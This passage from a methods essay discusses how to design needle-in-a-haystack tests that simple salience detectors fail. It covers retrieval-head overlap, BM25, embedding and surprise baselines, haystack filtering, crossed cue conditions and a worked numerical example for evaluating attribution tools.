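| MDQA | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 64–80% | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| MuSiQue | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 45–67% | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Citation | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 54–90% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Models trained on synthetic data use many of the same retrieval heads as models trained on real data. On MuSiQue, between 76% and 87% of the retrieval heads in each synthetic-data model were also retrieval heads in the real-data model. A head found using needles is therefore a reasonable candidate for a retrieval head on ordinary text too.

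It is less clear whether the overlap predicts performance. Zhao and colleagues describe the relationship as strong for MuSiQue and the citation task, but their calculation includes the real-data model, which shares 100% of its heads with itself and has the highest F1. Without that model and the models trained on subsets of real data, the correlation remains perfect for the citation task, drops to 0.40 for MuSiQue and disappears for MDQA. None of these figures is precise, because each task has only five datasets. Mistral's published correlations were lower (0.16, 0.40 and 0.82). When the researchers fine-tuned all of Llama instead of only the attention layers, the correlations fell to 0.36 for MuSiQue and 0.58 for the citation task.

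The clearest evidence that a model needs more than the right heads comes from MDQA. Training on one synthetic dataset recovered 80% of the real-data heads but reached an F1 of only 0.49, while training on real questions restricted to "when" and "where" recovered 66% and reached 0.63. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues ran the real-data model and a synthetic-data model on the same question and copied the outputs of selected heads from the first into the second. For the model trained on random codes, copying the heads that both models shared raised F1 from 0.48 to 0.73, while copying heads that only the real-data model used lowered it to 0.43. They conclude that synthetic data trains many of the right heads, but less well, perhaps because earlier layers pass them different information.

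That conclusion fits this example better than it fits some others. For another synthetic dataset, copying randomly chosen heads worked best. After full fine-tuning, copying the heads missing from the synthetic model worked best slightly more often than copying the shared ones.

The "real" data is also partly artificial. Zhao and colleagues lengthened the real MuSiQue contexts with the same repeated sentences about grass and sky, so any paragraph of facts would stand out. They filled the MDQA contexts with paragraphs retrieved by a search program, which are more natural distractors. MDQA was also the task on which synthetic training fell furthest short of real training, and on which head overlap was the weakest predictor of performance.

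The heads also differed according to their role. Llama's head scores on MDQA and MuSiQue, where the model copies an answer from the text, had a cosine similarity of 0.84. Mostly different heads picked out supporting passages in the citation task, and their scores had similarities of only 0.15 and 0.28 to those two sets. Even within the citation task, their similarity to the heads that copied the document numbers was only 0.08. They were mainly in the middle layers, while the copying heads were mostly in the last two thirds of the model. This supports the suspicion that a score based on copying misses heads that detect evidence expressed in different words. However, the scoring rules also differed, so the heads' roles may not explain all of the dissimilarity.

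### Shared words in ordinary questions

Removing every shared word from a test would not make it more realistic, because people tend to ask about things by name. One of MDQA's questions is "what is don quixote's horse's name". The paragraph with the answer, which nobody inserted to match the question, begins by saying that Rocinante is Don Quixote's horse. It repeats three of the question's six words exactly, and a fourth if we ignore the possessive ending of "horse's".

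NoCha gives an idea of how well shared words can locate the evidence for a claim about a novel. Karpinska and colleagues used BM25, a keyword search method, to rank excerpts of about 285 words by how closely they matched each claim, then gave GPT-4o only the top 5, 25 or 50. The table shows how many claim pairs GPT-4o judged correctly.

| Evidence needed | 5 excerpts | 25 excerpts | 50 excerpts |
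|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 46.7% | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| A longer passage | 22.9% | 43.8% | 45.8% |
| The whole book | 25.9% | 29.3% | 41.4% |

Fifty excerpts, on average 17% of a book, were usually enough for claims that depended on one or two sentences, which suggests that the keyword search often found the evidence. Five excerpts were often too few. GPT-4o then did no better than guessing on claims that needed a longer passage or the whole book. The first row again covers only 15 pairs, so each pair changes the score by almost seven points.

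Word overlap helped GPT-4o find the right part of the book, but GPT-4o could not have used it to tell which claim was true. The two claims in a pair concern the same event and often differ in a single detail, so a keyword search will tend to return similar excerpts for both. In Kamradt's test, by contrast, finding the words that match the question is enough to find the answer.

Unlike Kamradt's needle, the evidence for the question about Don Quixote's horse also has a competing paragraph in the same context. That paragraph describes a sculpture of Don Quixote on his horse, and it contains the same three words as well as "horse". A search for shared words would find both paragraphs and could not choose between them by counting matches. The overlap between a question and its evidence is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the rest of the context overlaps with the question too.

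Shared wording is thus a real feature of the questions people ask, and handling it well is a useful ability. But needle tests usually hold the overlap constant and do not measure its effect. Kamradt's needle shares the same words with its question in every run, so even thousands of runs cannot show how a tool would do with less overlap. The overlap varies in ordinary questions, but testers can learn from this variation only if they record it. A high average score on natural documents could still come mostly from questions whose evidence a keyword search would have ranked first.

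## Designing a test that a salience detector fails

Before trying a tool on a needle test, a tester can run text-only baselines on the same contexts to see whether salience alone is enough to pass. Four simple baselines, each of which picks one passage from the context, cover most of the ways a needle stands out.

| Baseline | Uses the question? | Passage it picks | Salience it detects |
|---|---|---|---|
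| Word overlap or BM25 | yes | the one that shares the most words with the question | repeated wording |
| Embedding similarity | yes | the one closest in meaning to the question | shared topic, even in different words |
| Distance from the haystack's topics | no | the one least similar, on average, to its five nearest neighbours | a topic foreign to the haystack |
| Surprise | no | the one that a language model predicts worst | odd strings, unusual wording, interruptions |

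Unlike a plain count of shared words, BM25 weights each word by its rarity. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026), which uses BM25 to look up material for exam questions, gives the weight as

IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5))

where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. In a context of 200 passages, a word found in only one gets a weight of 4.90, and a word found in all of them gets 0.0025. BM25 adds up the weights of the question's words that occur in a passage, with adjustments for repeated words and for the passage's length. BM25 would easily find Bayram's needle about a secret passphrase, because "passphrase" is in the question and rarely occurs in old books.

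*IdioLink* (2026), a benchmark for matching idioms with literal expressions, also uses BM25 to estimate how well a system could do through surface overlap alone. It runs the search once with the whole query sentence and once with only the idiom. A needle tester could search with the full question and then with only its names and rare words. A needle that shares no words with the question scores zero, as do many other passages, so the tester should break ties at random.

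The surprise of a passage of n tokens is

surprise = −(1 ÷ n) × Σ log p(token | the text before it)

summed over its tokens. Random codes score high because nothing in the text predicts their characters. Small flaws can also raise the score. Michalak and Abreu noticed that Kamradt's needle is slightly ungrammatical ("is eat a sandwich") when a model called Jamba repeated it with the grammar corrected. To detect interruptions, the tester can compute the surprise of each passage with and without the text before it. A sentence that belongs in an essay usually becomes more predictable after the preceding paragraph, while an inserted one gains little. The tester should use a different language model from the one under study, or the baseline would no longer be text-only.

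Combining the four scores in one classifier is also worthwhile, because a needle that ranks tenth on each score might be the only passage to rank high on all four.

### How strong should a baseline be?

Banerjee and colleagues compared three ways of ranking the lines of a NoLiMa haystack. They used BM25, an embedding search, and the same embedding search with its results reordered by Qwen3-Reranker-8B, a language model trained to judge how relevant a passage is to a question. The table shows how many top-ranked lines, out of 5,671 in a million-character haystack, each method needed to include all the evidence for every question.

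| Ranking method | One-hop questions | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 307 | 1,061 |
| Embedding similarity | 104 | 920 |
| Reranker | 1 | 149 |

The reranker put the one-hop needle first every time, at every length from 10,000 characters up. A tool's success on the one-hop questions would therefore not show that it can do more than the reranker.

The reranker may well have inferred that a vegan cannot eat fish, in which case it did not rely on salience. Testers can remove the cues that simple detectors use, but they cannot stop a competent reader from finding the answer to an answerable question. A good test should therefore make the simple baselines fail and include cases in which the text stays the same but the model's use of it changes.

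### Two ways of preparing a haystack

Modarressi and colleagues filtered NoLiMa's haystacks to remove distracting words and rival answers:

1. They embedded every word in the haystack with a retrieval model called Contriever and compared it with the keywords of the questions.
2. For each keyword, one of the researchers read the 20 most similar words and flagged those that were close in meaning or spelling. They deleted every sentence containing a flagged word.
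3. They cut the remaining text into overlapping chunks of 1,000 characters and asked Llama 3.3 70B each question about each chunk. The model had to reply "N/A" or explain how the chunk stated or strongly implied an answer.
4. The same researcher read the chunks that the model had flagged and decided what to remove.
5. They repeated the scan until there was nothing left to remove.

As a check, each question's needle was put into 100 random chunks, and Llama passed 99.8% of the time. So it rarely misses an answer phrased like a needle, though it might miss a hint spread over several pages of a novel.

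Chroma had the opposite aim of making its needles blend in:

1. It split the haystack into chunks of one to three sentences and embedded them.
2. It compressed each embedding to 50 numbers and ran HDBSCAN, a program that groups points in dense regions into clusters and leaves isolated points out.
3. The researchers read 20 representative chunks from each of the largest clusters to learn their themes and style, such as the anecdotes with writing advice in Graham's essays.
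4. They wrote a question on that theme and checked that the haystack did not already answer it.
5. They wrote eight needles by hand and checked that HDBSCAN placed each in the theme's cluster with a probability above 0.9.

That probability describes where the needle lies among the embeddings. A reader may have more than a 10% chance of noticing the needle, because it could still interrupt a paragraph or contain an odd phrase.

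The two procedures conflict. NoLiMa's filter removes passages on the needle's topic, which makes the needle more distinctive. Chroma's method keeps those passages, along with ones that nearly answer the question. It may also keep some that do answer it, because Chroma read only the ten closest chunks.

A tester could compromise by skipping NoLiMa's word filter but keeping its scan for rival answers. This would remove passages that answer the question and leave those that only share its topic. An on-topic haystack is likely to contain many borderline cases, so the tester would have to review more passages by hand, and would also have to rerun the baselines on the filtered text.

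### Crossing the cues

Suppose a detector picks out any passage that repeats the question's words or is off-topic. A needle like Kamradt's has both cues, so removing only one of them will never make this detector fail. It fails only when both are missing, so the test has to vary the cues in combination. Combining shared wording (present or absent), topical fit (good or poor), and a distractor (present or absent) gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions.

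The needle can stay the same in all eight, so changes in its wording cannot explain the results. In this invented example, the needle is "The clinic moved its records to the basement in March."

| What varies | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Where did the clinic move its records?" | "Which level now houses patient files?" |
| Haystack | minutes of a hospital board | essays about startups |
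| Distractor | none | "The clinic moved its pharmacy to the second floor in June." |

The needle contains four of the seven words in the direct question, and the distractor contains three. Neither contains any of the words in the reworded question. Counting shared words therefore picks the needle for the direct question but cannot choose between the two sentences for the reworded one. The two sentences have the same form, so they are about equally out of place among the startup essays. They give different answers, so the model's reply usually shows which one it relied on.

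The three factors still affect one another. Among startup essays, the needle is probably the only sentence about a clinic, so a search by meaning will find it even when the question is reworded. The tester should therefore run every baseline in all eight conditions rather than assume that a needle is inconspicuous because it shares no words with the question.

At a minimum, the test compares one distractor with none. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varies the proportion of hard distractors in 128,000-token contexts and reports that their effect on accuracy is nonlinear. A tester who tries only one number of distractors therefore cannot assume that doubling it would double the loss of accuracy.

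Running one needle at 26 depths gives 26 results but still tests only one wording. Choo and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by resampling whole families of related requests to estimate their margins of error. A needle tester should likewise resample needles rather than individual runs. Choo and colleagues also finalized their set of misleading requests before evaluating any classifier on it, which prevents researchers from choosing cases that favour their own tool.

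### Changing the question

The tester can also keep the whole context and ask about the pharmacy instead. As with RULER's needles, the former distractor then becomes the evidence span, and the needle about the records is irrelevant. Let s be a tool's score for a sentence, and let

D = s(records sentence) − s(pharmacy sentence)

A tool that tracks the evidence should give a positive D for the question about records and a negative D for the question about the pharmacy. If D stays the same, the tool is responding to the sentences themselves or to their surroundings.

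This control does not rule out matching between the question and the text. If the new question is "Where did the clinic move its pharmacy?", counting shared words will also select the pharmacy sentence. The tester should reword both questions (the new one could be "Which level now dispenses medicines?") and report how often an embedding search switches sentences. The tester should also check by ablation that the records sentence no longer affects the answer, since a sentence can influence a reply just by being present.

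### Comparing used and unused needles

A tool can pass the question swap by analyzing the text, without tracking what the model does. To rule this out, the tester needs cases where the model used the needle and cases where it did not, with the text kept as similar as possible.

*Short-Context Dominance* (2025) identifies runs of the first kind. It inserts a random six-digit number into ordinary text, asks the model for the number, and keeps only the runs with a correct answer, since the model could hardly have guessed it. The discarded runs are also useful for testing a tool, once ablation has confirmed that the needle had no effect.

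Asking the model which lines it used is quicker but unreliable. When Banerjee and colleagues asked GPT-5 questions about several news articles, it usually answered correctly but cited every required line for only 36% of the questions. They also warn that a citation does not guarantee faithful reasoning.

A probe that reads activations before the model replies also cannot distinguish two runs of the same model on the same text. Those activations are essentially identical, even if random sampling produces a correct reply in one run and a wrong reply in the other. The tester has to change something other than the sampling, and changing the model keeps the text the same.

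Suppose model A uses needle X but not needle Y, and model B uses Y but not X. A fixed text-only detector ranks the needles the same way for both models, so unless it gives ties, it is right about one model and wrong about the other, and gets exactly half right over many such pairs. A tool that reads each model's internals could get them all right. A text-only classifier trained separately for each model could also do better than half by learning which kinds of wording that model handles well, so the tester should include one as a baseline.

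Testing attribution tools requires another precaution, because they take the model's reply as input. If the reply contains the random number, a text search is enough to show that the model probably used the needle. The needle could instead state a fact that model A can supply without it and model B cannot. With the needle present, both models give the same reply, but deleting it changes only B's. Leave-one-out would pass this test by construction, since it also works by deletion, so the test is more informative for tools based on attention or gradients.

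Contradicting what a model knows is another way to get both kinds of run. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' tests, one sentence describes a character as lactose intolerant and another falsely states that black coffee contains milk. With contradictory sentences like this, GLM-5.2 gave the expected answer in 72% of cases and GPT-OSS-120B in 8%. Both have open weights, so researchers can read their activations. But a model might name the lactose-intolerant character whatever the text says about coffee. Deleting the false sentence would show whether it affected the answer.

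### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a tester prepares 100 contexts with salient needles and 100 with non-salient ones. Each context has 200 passages, one of which is the needle, and a method finds the needle if it ranks that passage first.

| Method | Salient needles found | Non-salient needles found |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 95% | 60% |
| Word overlap | 93% | 8% |
| Guessing | 0.5% | 0.5% |

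On its own, the tool's 95% shows only that it does better than guessing. Word overlap finds 93%, so a trivial method can achieve nearly all of this success. The tool found between two and seven of the seven salient needles that word overlap missed. Those are the only salient cases in which it improved on word overlap, and a net lead of two needles could easily be chance.

The non-salient needles provide better evidence, although the tool finds fewer of them. It found at least 52 that word overlap missed, so it cannot just be counting shared words. Choo and colleagues' probes showed a similar pattern. They were less accurate on the misleading requests but outperformed word counts by a larger margin.

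But the tool might be finding the needles by matching topics. If an embedding search found 57% of the same needles, the tool's lead would shrink to three percentage points, and the needles would still be salient in meaning, though not in wording. If all four baselines combined found only 10%, the tester could conclude that the tool uses more than the tested cues, though a competent reader might still do as well as the tool.

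The drop from 95% on salient needles to 60% on non-salient ones has two possible explanations. If the model used all 100 non-salient needles, the tool missed 40 that it should have found. If the model used only 65, including the 60 that the tool found, the tool found 92% of the needles it should have, which is almost as good as its result on salient needles. The tester cannot tell which explanation is right without knowing which needles the model used.

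Finally, only a comparison of matched pairs of used and unused needles supports the claim that the tool's output depends on what the model did. Suppose the tool ranks the needle first in 60% of the runs in which the model used it. If it also does so in 57% of the runs in which the model did not use it, the tool mostly follows the text. If the second figure is 4%, the tool follows the model's use of the needle.

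### What these precautions cost

Rewording a question can make it harder, as the dispute over NoLiMa's extra reasoning step shows. Trying the questions in short contexts first is a partial safeguard. Banerjee and colleagues did this for their questions about companies and products. At 10,000 characters, every frontier model they tested gave the right answer and cited the right lines at least 98% of the time. A tester could require a similar score on both the direct and reworded questions, although questions that are equally easy in a short context may not be equally easy in a long one.

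Small changes in wording also affect the baselines. When Banerjee and colleagues changed "he has been vegan for years" to "being vegan for years", the needle's similarity to the question rose slightly with most of the ten character names they tried. Changing only the name also shifted the similarity. In a long haystack, a small shift can move a needle past many other lines in the similarity ranking, so the tester should measure each final version, not just its template.

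When a needle blends in with the surrounding text, the question about it may have more than one correct answer. If the clinic needle is inserted into a hospital board's minutes, the minutes might also mention a later move of the same records, or a second clinic. Modarressi and colleagues avoided a related ambiguity by using only keywords with one clear association. They rejected "Cambridge" as a clue to the United Kingdom because other countries have a Cambridge too. Adding an unusual name or date would make the clinic needle unambiguous, but it would also give a detector a rare string to find.

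The model may also fail so often that few successful runs remain. Llama 3.1 8B, which several of the interpretability studies used, scored 65.7% on NoLiMa at 1,000 tokens and 14.2% at 32,000. The lower score still leaves about 1,070 successes out of 7,540 tests, but they come from at most 58 question-needle pairs, and probably from the easier ones.

Keeping only the runs in which the model answers correctly can make salience a confound again. Suppose the model in the worked example answers only 20 of the 100 non-salient questions correctly, and those 20 include all eight questions whose needles word overlap can find. Word overlap then finds 40% of the needles in the successful runs, compared with 8% in the full set. The tester should therefore recalculate the baselines after discarding runs.

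Newer models fail less often, but the best results come from closed ones. With a million characters of text, GPT-5 correctly answered all of Banerjee and colleagues' one-hop questions and 94% of the two-hop ones when it did not have to cite its evidence. GLM-5.2, an open model, answered 50% and 25% at that length, and 88% and 50% at 100,000 characters. Each figure comes from only 16 tests, but the results suggest that researchers who need access to activations will get many more usable runs from shorter contexts.

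Shortening the context does not necessarily make the needle much easier to find from its surface features, since for two-hop questions the embedding search had to go through a similar share of the text at 10,000 characters as at a million. Guessing does become easier, because there are fewer lines to choose from, and the results apply only to the lengths tested.
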